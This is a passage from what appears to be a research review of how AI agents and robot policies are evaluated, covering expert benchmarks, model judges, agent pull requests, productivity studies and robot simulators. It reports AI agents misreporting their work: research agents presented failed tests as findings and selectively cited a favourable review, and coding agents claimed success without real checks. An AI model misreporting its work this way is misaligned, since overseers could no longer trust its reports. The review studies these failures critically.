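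Agents did far better from the start on GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark from around the same time. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations and published results for 220 of them. For each task, an expert in the occupation read the request and ranked two or more deliverables without being told which was the human's. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional 47.6% of the time. In an updated round, the top model reached roughly 74%. A separate version, GDPval-AA v2, rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* lists Claude Opus 5 at 1861 on it, which is not a win rate against experts.

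The best launch scores were 2.5% on one benchmark and 47.6% on GDPval, perhaps because the tasks are quite different. GDPval's took professionals about seven hours on average, compared with 28.9 on the other benchmark, and Mazeika and colleagues describe them as work that many professions share, such as writing and web search. Even within GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks. The pass mark is probably not the main reason for the gap, since on both benchmarks the agent's work passes if it is at least as good as a professional's.

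Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and the most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but not as good as the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were catastrophic. In another 23%, the new expert preferred the model's version. GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, so on these figures fewer than one in five of its deliverables were unfit for use. That is a much more favorable result than the August code review's, which assessed whether the work could be used without changes.

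The experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable, while doing the task took 404. Suppose a professional lets GPT-5 try first, reviews the result, and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where it isn't better. Reviewing and redoing work then takes an average of about 355 minutes per task. Patwardhan and colleagues put the speed-up at 1.12 times, compared with 90 times if nobody has to check or redo anything. Their calculation leaves out the consequences of serious errors that the reviewer misses.

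Both benchmarks also leave out much of what makes a job hard to check. GDPval supplies the full context in the request, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their length. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to accompany real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI can automate whole professions.

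### Model judges and experts

Since experts are slow, Patwardhan and colleagues also trained a model judge, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. Graders score each comparison 1 if they choose the model's work, 0 if they choose the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is one minus the difference between their scores, averaged over the comparisons. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the judge and experts and 70.8% between experts.

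The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because coin flips would score 50%. Measured from that baseline, the judge achieves about three quarters of the agreement that experts achieve with each other. The experts' own agreement is not very far above 50%.

The judge is less reliable for some models than its average agreement suggests. Agreement is highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's, and falls as models improve. It is lower again for capable OpenAI models. The judge is built on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect the lower agreement with evidence that models favour their own output. This is a problem for developers choosing between two strong models, because they need the judge to be reliable in these cases. The judge also couldn't properly handle 12 of the 220 tasks, for example because they required internet access. OpenAI still recommends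 human experts for grading.

Agreement among several AI judges doesn't show that their verdicts are accurate, since they could all give a high rating to a tidy spreadsheet with the wrong totals. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had three models from different developers (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini) compare AI work on GDPval tasks with the expert's version. Each pair of models gave exactly the same verdict between 72.3% and 77.2% of the time. OpenAI measured agreement differently, so these figures don't show that the models agree with each other more than experts do.

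### Research questions

Research is even harder to grade, partly because peer reviewers are so inconsistent. In two experiments, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. A developer could exploit this inconsistency by submitting many AI-written papers and announcing only the accepted ones.

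In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use what they call shadow evaluations instead of peer review. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that isn't public yet, then ask the paper's own authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

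They ran this on two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One asked how language models' personas are structured and how far one can control them. The other asked how to detect when a tabular model's input data has drifted from what the model was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra computing for experiments and open access to the web.

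The authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, "reject" and "strong reject". They were impressed by the literature reviews and thought the initial hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The engineering also worked, and the agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help. But the agents dropped their best ideas after small tests on hand-picked or synthetic data and wrote up the negative results as findings. In the second paper, they failed a few times to find a signal inside the model, then claimed that no such signal existed. Both papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, which a simple program could have caught.

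Unlike the agents in METR's studies, these agents received feedback. A model acting as a conference referee reviewed their drafts over about fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later, but it listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting over. One outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports even though all the other reviews were harsher.

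Kirgis and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the AI referee can recognise bad research, and therefore whether developers could train agents against it, because both papers it reviewed were bad. A referee that rejects everything would have the same record. To estimate how often it wrongly rejects papers, one would have to show it good ones too. It also mostly gave "weak reject" verdicts to papers that the experts rejected outright.

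Two papers is a tiny sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The core team discloses that some of its members are publicly sceptical of runaway AI self-improvement. I don't think bias explains scores this low, but it could matter for a borderline paper. In a further run on the data-drift question only, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in many of the same ways, though it found a real-world dataset to work with. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the Opus agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

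### What the reviewers never see

All of these studies end once the reviewer has judged a finished piece of work. A maintainer who rejects a patch because it will be hard to maintain is making a prediction, and nobody in METR's study could check it, because the patches went into private copies of old code that no one would develop further. A reviewer may accept a patch that causes trouble six months later, or reject one for its style that would have run for years without a problem. Researchers can begin to identify these mistakes only with records from live projects, which show what people later revert or repair.

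The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that takes time to evaluate, such as search engine optimisation, which can take weeks or months to improve a client's ranking. It includes logos and advertisements, but evaluators judge whether a client would accept an advertisement, not whether it sells anything. A GDPval expert can likewise judge which of two sales plans is better argued without knowing which would have sold more.

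This also limits what the agreement figures mean. The 68%, 70.8% and 94.4% figures all compare human judgements with other human judgements. Measuring how often reviewers accept work that later fails, or reject work that would have succeeded, requires tracking the outcomes of both accepted and rejected work. Rejected work is harder to track because it is usually never used.

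## What happens to agent-written software after submission

Records from live projects show what happens to a patch after review, but they are observational. People decided which tasks to give to agents and which results to submit, so a high merge rate may partly reflect those choices.

### Merges and time to decision

Much of the public evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. It includes 33,596 pull requests from repositories with more than 100 stars. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* found that projects had merged 71.5% of these, closed 21.6% without merging, and left 6.9% open. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) used a filtered set of 7,156 pull requests from the same dataset and found quite different rates for some agents.

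| Agent | Merged, full set | Merged, filtered set | Median time to decision, full set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 77.9% | Under 1 hour |
| Devin | 53.8% | 61.6% | 9 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 68.0% | 13 hours |

Copilot's rate can be 25 points higher depending on which pull requests are counted. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found Codex ahead in most task categories, so easier tasks don't fully explain its lead. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that Claude's pull requests were more likely to be merged than those of Copilot, Cursor or Devin, with no significant difference between Claude and Codex.

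How each tool submits work may explain part of the gap. Copilot's agent pushes its work to a draft pull request once someone assigns it an issue, so its failures are public. Codex users assign tasks in a separate interface and can discard a bad result before opening a pull request. That would raise Codex's merge rate and shorten its decision times even if its code were no better.

Decision times can also mislead because some pull requests close without a decision. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studied agents' fixes for slow code, found that projects merged successful fixes within hours, while rejections took about a day and often more than a week. But Devin closes its own pull requests after seven days of inactivity. One of these, in the scheduling project cal.com, closed after 209.8 hours without a human decision or comment, and the data record it as a rejection that took almost nine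 days.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that agents wrote 71.6% of the review comments in AIDev and that 61.4% of agent pull requests there have no recorded review. Maintainers may have read some of those pull requests without leaving a trace. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests by people working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else.

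*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that the share of pull requests reviewed by a human was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI work than for human work. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

### A company that doubled its merged work

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Merged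 pull requests per engineer rose 2.31-fold.

AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. He et al. compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using coworkers' output in the same month to control for company-wide changes. Their main estimate is a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use reached by April 2026. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with coworkers who had not yet adopted AI, estimate average effects of roughly 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. He et al. argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect remains less certain than its direction.

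They call the results an "upper envelope" because conditions at the company were unusually favourable. It was young and enthusiastic about AI, was willing to pay for as much of it as developers wanted, and had many new repositories. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. The estimated gain in older ones was only 12%, which is not distinguishable from zero. A company whose engineers mostly maintain old code should therefore expect a smaller gain.

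The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which is good evidence that developers didn't hit the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, although more lines may just mean wordier code.

The headline figure understates how much review changed. Pull requests increased 3.1-fold while reviewers increased 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Pull requests that still received such comments did not move faster than before, so the company kept up mainly by sending less work through careful human review.

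He and colleagues describe the merge rate as roughly flat, but it fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. After adjusting for size, AI-written pull requests merged about as often as others by the same author in the same month, so they don't seem to have been singled out for rejection. Merge rates are also a weak measure of quality once review becomes more lenient or automated, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and the 91% and 85% partly reflect decisions by different evaluators.

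Evidence from after the merge is more useful, and it shows no sudden drop in quality. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the week after merging AI-written work, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other work, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. This suggests that they were busier in general, rather than repairing AI code. But the data do not show whether a fix touched the AI-written code, and a week is too short to reveal a slow rise in maintenance costs.

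### How long merged code lasts

Agent code may be disposable, in that projects merge it quickly and soon rewrite or delete it. GitClear, a software analytics company, reported that developers were revising AI-assisted code within two weeks increasingly often. Popescu and colleagues tracked lines from agent and human pull requests for up to three weeks, and He and colleagues cite that study as evidence of rising churn. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) re-examines an earlier comparison of agent and human code in the same repositories. According to its subtitle, measurement choices "decide the verdict".

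The measured survival rate of agent-written code can depend on whether a study counts lines or pull requests. Suppose an agent adds 5,000 lines in one pull request, which nobody touches again, and 50 lines in each of nine others, which people completely rewrite within a month. About 92% of the lines survive, but only 10% of the pull requests. *Will It Survive?* (2026) gives every pull request the same weight, which keeps one huge change from dominating the result. The result can also depend on the software that traces lines through a project's history, for example if it counts a line moved to another file as deleted.

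Survival is also an ambiguous measure of quality. Code may last because it works well or because nobody uses it, and useful code often changes because people build on it. *Will It Survive?* summarises one study which found that people's most common reason for modifying AI-generated files was to extend features. Another study it summarises found that only 3.68% of agent pull requests were followed by a fix within 30 days, though this was a higher rate than for human pull requests.

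*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) started with the AIDev agent pull requests and 4,027 human ones from the same repositories, then followed the merged changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from each other than they did from people. An average for agent code therefore depends heavily on which agents contributed most of the sample.

Some problems are already visible when the code merges. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults, on 1,210 merged agent bug fixes in Python projects. Most of the issues the fixes introduced were "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain. Bugs were less common but often severe. The differences between agents largely disappeared after adjusting for the size of the change. Scanner warnings are an imperfect measure of quality because some never cause trouble,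 but the study found that merging was not a reliable sign of quality.

There is much less evidence on production incidents, such as outages and data loss. No study seems to have traced incidents to merged agent code across many projects or companies. That would require records of which change caused each incident and who or what wrote the change. Companies rarely publish such records, and He and colleagues did not have them. The flat revert rate therefore doesn't rule out rare but serious failures.

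### Agents that build on their own code

A benchmark can test part of maintainability without months of waiting. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) has 69 tasks, each a chain of 5 to 15 large programming requests, and the agent starts each request with the code it left after the previous one. One task asks for an interpreter for the programming language Lua, written in Java, and then for upgrades from Lua 5.1 to 5.5. Version 5.3 introduces a separate integer type that changes some numerical results, so an agent that assumed a single number type has to revise its earlier work.

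Each step has a time budget of two to four hours and its own hidden tests. Most of these tests also check that earlier features still work. An attempt solves the task only if it passes every step. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, succeeded in 18.5% of attempts and solved 31.9% of the tasks at least once in four tries. Thirty-eight of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

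The low solve rate doesn't necessarily mean that the agents' code became harder to extend. An agent with an independent 81% chance of passing each of eight steps would also complete the whole chain 18.5% of the time, even if its earlier code never made later steps harder. Researchers could isolate the effect of inherited code by having agents attempt the same step starting from either their own code or an expert's reference solution. If the agents did much worse with their own code, that would be direct evidence that it is hard to maintain.

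The benchmark also doesn't measure how easily a person could maintain the code. Its tests interact with the program only through its commands or file formats, so a tangled program passes if it behaves correctly. An agent may be able to extend code that a person would struggle to understand, but a person might also notice a bad design decision that an agent would build on. A controlled experiment by Borg and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found no maintainability penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI help. Neither the benchmark nor the experiment covers years of changing requirements and staff.

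### From code to releases and downloads

Even maintainable code is only useful if someone ships it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied over 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools. They matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly one year earlier, then compared how their output changed. Using the previous year avoids comparing adopters with developers who may be using AI privately. People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period, so every match had to have opened a pull request on the corresponding date. When the researchers applied the same method to two non-AI tools, adoption had very little effect, which makes a general burst of activity a less likely explanation.

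Together, autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone increased early measures of output, such as lines of code, much more than late ones, such as releases. Lines of code rose to 17.3 times their previous level, commits (saved sets of changes) to 2.8 times, pull requests to 2.5 times, the number of projects a developer worked on to 1.5 times, and releases to 1.3 times. The rise in commits is the widely reported 180% increase in coding activity.

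Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with effort at the current one. More code helps only a little if people have no more time to review it, combine it and prepare a release. If output from one stage rises by a factor A while everything else stays fixed, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

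Here θ measures how strongly the next stage depends on the previous one, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which means the inputs are poor substitutes and makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

The comparison between 180% and 30% slightly exaggerates the bottleneck. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose 140%, which is still far more than 30%. The release figure also covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting AI, a minority of the sample. It counts releases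 but not their contents, so a team that puts twice as many features into each monthly release shows no gain.

These percentages are averages across developers, not increases in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects for less active developers, so the average increase in their data may also be larger than the increase in total output.

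Demirer and colleagues studied the last stage, use, on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading software. The number of new apps rose overall, though it changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or good apps may take longer than three months to find users. Either explanation fits the data. The data also exclude software that companies build for internal use, where AI could be more valuable.

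### What people delegate and submit

Projects merged 71.5% of the AIDev pull requests, while METR's maintainer study implied that maintainers would accept about 23% of agents' attempts. These figures can both be right because METR gave agents a fixed list of issues and one attempt at each, whereas a developer on GitHub can choose a suitable task, discard bad attempts and revise the rest. If an agent attempts 100 tasks, its user submits the best 40 and the project merges 30 of those, the merge rate is 75% but the agent has succeeded on only 30% of its tasks. The projects also differ in how strict they are.

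Comparing the same people's work removes some of these differences. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises a study by Watanabe and colleagues, which found that projects merged Claude Code pull requests less often than ones the same developers wrote themselves. But those developers may have kept the important changes for themselves, or given the agent chores that the project didn't much need. Selection can raise or lower an agent's merge rate.

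Companies also choose which kinds of work to automate. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about agents in production or pilot use, in fields including finance, technology and healthcare. They recruited respondents through AI events, an online course and professional networks, so these results describe fairly well-connected builders whose agents had already reached users. Not everyone answered every question.

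Of these teams, 80% built agents to raise productivity and only 12% to reduce risk. Pan and colleagues note that productivity is easy to measure by timing the work, while the benefits of lower risk take much longer to appear. The teams also limited the agents' autonomy. In 68% of systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, with model judges as a supplement. Many of these agents may work well because their builders chose tasks that people could check and then paid people to check them. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how they would perform with less supervision or on tasks their builders avoided.

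A company could reduce this selection problem by listing tasks that either a person or an agent could do, randomly assigning each task to one or the other, and recording every attempt, including those never submitted. It could then compare merges, later repairs and incidents between the two groups. The results would cover only the tasks the company was willing to list.

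## Testing robots with physical trials and simulators

Physical trials are slow, so tests of robots tend to be small, and luck can greatly affect their results. Researchers have tried to get more evidence by sharing trials among laboratories, automating them, and replacing some with simulations.

### One physical trial

Most of these tests compare policies, which are programs that turn camera images and an instruction, such as "put the eggplant in the sink", into robot movements. In each trial, people set up the scene, let the policy control the robot until it finishes or runs out of time, judge the result, and reset the scene.

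A policy can fail just because a lamp or a camera has moved, so evaluators need to set up the scene carefully. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test rig that holds the robot arms, cameras and lights in fixed positions. The rig also overlays a picture of the intended scene on the live camera image so that the evaluator can put every object back in its place.

It can be hard to judge whether a robot has completed a task. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it somewhere. The robot might close its gripper without holding the cup, or go through all the washing movements without getting the cup clean. Evaluators also have to decide how much of a task the robot must complete to succeed. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) counts a cloth as folded once the robot has folded it a quarter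 of the way along the diagonal, a looser standard than most households would accept.

Zhou and colleagues report that a thorough evaluation of OpenVLA, an open-source policy, took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of human labour. Each trial took roughly 2.4 minutes, which included resetting the scene, running the policy and recording the result. A person normally has to be present for all three steps, although the robot is working during only one of them.

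### How many trials a comparison needs

Researchers typically compare robot policies on only 20 to 30 real trials (Badithela, Snyder et al., 2025, *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*). Suppose one policy succeeds 60% of the time and another 70%. With 25 trials each, the worse policy will score higher about 19% of the time and tie about 9% of the time. A standard significance test would detect the difference only about 12% of the time.

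The usual formula for the number of trials each policy needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For 60% and 70%, the answer is about 350 trials per policy.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Labour for both policies, at 2.4 minutes per trial |
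|---|---|---|
| 60% and 90% | About 30 | 2 hours |
| 60% and 80% | About 80 | 6 hours |
| 60% and 70% | About 350 | 28 hours |
| 60% and 65% | About 1,470 | 118 hours |

The usual 20 to 30 trials are barely enough to tell a mediocre policy from an excellent one. Longer tasks, such as clearing a table rather than opening a drawer, make finer comparisons slow. If each table-clearing trial takes ten minutes, comparing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time would take about 117 hours, or nearly three working weeks, for one task in one kitchen.

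Researchers can somewhat reduce the number of trials they need. They can test both policies on the same layouts, so that neither gets easier scenes by chance. They can also use statistical methods that let them stop once the evidence is strong enough, or score partial progress instead of recording only success or failure. Chen and colleagues' benchmark uses matched layouts and partial scores. Each policy gets 10 trials on each of 18 real tasks, and three evaluators who don't know which policy they are watching score every trial. Ten trials provide little information about any single task, but the full set of 180 could reliably detect a difference in success rates of roughly 14 percentage points.

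Simulation makes it practical to run many more trials than on physical robots. In a post introducing its own simulator, NVIDIA calculates that 1,030 runs give one policy's success rate a margin of error of about two percentage points. That margin covers only random variation within the simulator, not the difference between the simulator and a real robot.

### Paired comparisons across laboratories

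A single laboratory can't test a general-purpose policy in many different places. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) therefore spreads testing across seven academic institutions that all have the same type of robot arm. An evaluator can set up any scene and choose any task. A central server picks two policies at random, and the evaluator runs them in turn from nearly the same starting position without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each policy's progress from 0 to 100, says which was better, and explains why.

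Conditions need to match only between the two trials in a pair, so testers don't have to reproduce the same kitchen in seven places. Tasks can also become harder as policies improve.

Turning pairs into a ranking requires a model of how often one policy beats another. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

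A computer then finds the abilities that make the observed results most likely. If A beats B in 75% of comparisons, A's ability is 1.1 higher than B's. If B also beats C 75% of the time, A should be 2.2 ahead of C and beat it 90% of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. The method can therefore rank policies without testing every pair.

This model assumes that all comparisons are made under the same conditions, which is false when evaluators choose their own tasks. A very easy or very hard task reveals little about which policy is better, and a policy may be good at drawers but bad at cloth. Atreya and colleagues add a difficulty for each of several hidden types of task and an adjustment for how well each policy suits each type. In their version, the chance that policy A beats policy B is the chance that A succeeds and B fails, averaged over the types. If A succeeds 70% of the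 time on one type and B succeeds 30% of the time, A wins outright in 49% of comparisons on that type and B wins in 9%. If both nearly always succeed, neither wins often. The algorithm infers the types from the preferences alone, but someone has to choose the number of types.

The experiment made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. After each comparison, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 trials. Atreya and colleagues ranked the policies by their average progress scores across all these trials and treated this as the best available ranking. Their paired method came closer to that ranking than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy did, and about 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking.

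This comparison favours the paired method because the reference ranking uses the same scenes, tasks and evaluators, and 1,224 of its 4,284 trials are the paired trials themselves. A conventional evaluation could disagree with the reference ranking just because it uses different tasks. The result still supports the argument for variety, since 44 trials on 17 tasks cannot represent everything people might ask a general-purpose robot to do.

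The preferences also measure more than success. Evaluators regularly gave both policies the same progress score but clearly preferred one, for example because it moved more swiftly or confidently. Someone who wants a robot at home may care about that too, but it means we can't infer a success rate from a high rank, and the best of seven policies could still fail most of the time.

Running the system as a public leaderboard also left some policies with too few results. Laboratories get their own policies tested in return for testing other people's. According to the blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often didn't complete all their assigned comparisons, and the leaderboard now marks policies with few results. One such policy was competing for first place when the post appeared. There were also many more policies than evaluators could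 test thoroughly.

Policies with few comparisons are more likely to appear at either end of a leaderboard. The standard error of a 50% win rate is about 11 percentage points with 20 comparisons and 2.5 with 400. If dozens of equally good policies enter, the top one will probably be one that had few comparisons and got lucky. Missing comparisons are a more serious problem if teams choose which ones to abandon. Each team hosts its policy on its own server, so it could in principle notice when the policy is in use and drop a comparison that is going badly. Collecting more comparisons would not remove the resulting bias. Nothing in the post shows that a team did this.

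### Automatic scoring and resets

Zhou and colleagues test policies on a physical robot without a person beside it. After a policy has run, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, answers a question such as "Is the drawer open?" A second policy then undoes what the first one did. Another model checks whether the reset worked, and if it didn't, the system tries again. If several attempts fail, the system messages a person on call.

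Each new task needs about 1,000 example images for the judge and 100 demonstrations for the reset policy. Zhou and colleagues report that the whole setup takes less than five hours, including one to three hours of human work.

In one 24-hour test, the system completed about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer and needed a person three times. Each trial took about 100 seconds, slightly slower than a person working continuously. At that pace, the system could finish the 700 trials needed to compare a policy that succeeds 60% of the time with one that succeeds 70% of the time in about 20 hours. Normal use would be slower because nobody responds immediately at night. Zhou and colleagues estimate that waiting for help would reduce a day's testing to about 19 hours, or around 670 trials at the same pace. They put the time a person spends fixing problems at three minutes, not counting time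 on call, compared with 16 hours to run the same number of trials by hand.

To check the automatic results, Zhou and colleagues tested six policies on five tasks, with 50 trials of each combination, and then repeated the tests with a human evaluator. The automatic and human success rates had an average correlation of 0.942, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. The two methods also ranked the policies in nearly the same order.

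Its mistakes don't all cancel out. In a detailed review of 50 trials, three were wrongly counted as successes after the reset policy had failed to reset the scene. If an eggplant is still in the sink from the last trial, the next policy can be scored as successful without doing anything. A 6% error rate hardly matters when comparing policies with success rates of 40% and 80%, but it could reverse the ranking of policies at 60% and 65%.

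The robot's performance also changed during testing. When Zhou and colleagues tested one policy nine times in a row, its success rate stayed within about ten percentage points for the first seven rounds but dropped after around eight hours, which they attribute to overheating motors. Without the repeated tests, someone might have blamed the policy. They now let the motors cool for 20 minutes every six hours. Alternating between policies also helps when comparing them, since a hot motor then affects all of them.

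The system also repeats any trial in which a motor fails and leaves the failed trial out of the results. This makes sense if the motor is faulty, but many of these failures happened because the policy had driven the arm hard into its surroundings. A rough policy therefore gets another try after some of its worst behaviour. A fair test of a household robot would have to count those collisions.

### Simulators as proxies for physical trials

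Simulation needs no physical reset. SIMPLER, an earlier simulator, reproduces real test scenes in a physics program. Zhou and colleagues compared it with physical trials and found that it matched some results well, such as those for opening a drawer. But one policy that was good at putting a real eggplant in a sink performed very poorly in simulation, so developers relying on the simulator might have discarded that policy. SIMPLER also couldn't simulate the cloth task.

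*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network instead of a physics program. Starting from real camera images, the network predicts what the cameras will show after the robot's next movement. The policy reacts to the predicted images, the network predicts the next ones, and this repeats for 30 seconds. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, then scores the video from 0 to 5.

Small prediction errors in the simulated video can build up until an object vanishes from the robot's hand. If the judge scored only success or failure, it would count this against the policy. The judge therefore looks for such errors in the view from the robot's wrist, where they are easiest to see, and gives the policy credit for the progress it made before the video went wrong.

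Jeon and colleagues tested eight policies from the paired-comparison leaderboard in simulation, starting from the first images of the leaderboard's real trials. Generating the 4,186 videos took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The simulated scores correlated at 0.989 with the real leaderboard scores, and the rank correlation was 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in an otherwise perfect ranking of eight policies would give 0.976, so the order was almost right. Scoring only success or failure reduced the rank correlation to 0.922.

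This is strong evidence that the simulator separates good policies from bad ones within this group, but it doesn't establish any policy's real success rate. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of real trials, and in 40%, 30% and 20% of simulated ones. The correlation is 1, but each simulated rate is half the real one. A buyer could use the simulator to choose among the three, but one who needed a robot that works 75% of the time and relied on the simulated rates would reject the only suitable policy.

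Eight policies are also a small sample for predicting how accurately the simulator will score a ninth. The eight were those that had been openly released, and both they and the simulator come from work based on the same robot setup and dataset. The simulator may predict poorly when a policy moves in unfamiliar ways. The correlation could also fall if developers repeatedly selected policies for high simulated scores, as Goodhart's law suggests.

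In a further test, Jeon and colleagues edited the starting images to show places such as a spacecraft, a mine and an operating room. The simulated scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the original leaderboard, and they suggest that the method could help to test policies safely before deployment in such places. But the leaderboard comes from trials in ordinary laboratories, so the correlation doesn't show whether the simulator can predict how well policies would work in the new places. A simulator that ignored the background would also get a high correlation, even if dust and darkness made every policy fail in a real mine.

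*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds physics simulations automatically from videos of real robots. The software makes a three-dimensional model of each object and estimates the object's physical properties and the camera's position. Crowdworkers then watch pairs of simulated attempts and choose the better one in each pair. Their 8,749 comparisons ranked six robot policies in the same order as a vision-language model did.

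That agreement supports the automatic scoring, but both judges watched simulated videos, so we can't tell from it whether real robots would behave the same way. The only check against physical trials used three policies and one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two of the policies succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in reality. Predicting each policy's result by coin toss would match all three real results one time in eight. Jangir and colleagues say that recreating many of their scenes physically would be very difficult, and that their system is meant to avoid such work. That's understandable, but their evidence is much weaker than that of Jeon and colleagues.

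Jangir and colleagues tested some policies on both SIMPLER's four scenes and 70 new scenes built from the same collection of robot videos. All of these policies scored much higher on SIMPLER's scenes. Jangir and colleagues think SIMPLER's small selection of scenes may make policies look too good. Alternatively, mistakes in the automatic reconstruction may make the new scenes unrealistically hard. Physical trials in a random sample of the scenes could settle this.

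| System | What it replaces | Comparison with physical trials |
|---|---|---|
| AutoEval | The person who scores and resets | Average correlation of 0.942, six policies on five tasks |
| RoboWorld | The robot, the scene and the scorer | Correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard, eight policies |
| RobotArena ∞ | The robot and the scene | Three matching outcomes on one task |

Absolute success rates vary so much between simulated tests that they mean little without a description of the tasks. On NVIDIA's RoboLab, a policy called π0-FAST succeeded in 23.3% of runs on one group of tasks and 6.4% on another. NVIDIA says RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with those from real-world paired comparisons, but π0-FAST could be ranked correctly with either success rate. Rankings also aren't very stable across leaderboards. According to the leaderboard post, no policy dominated all of them.

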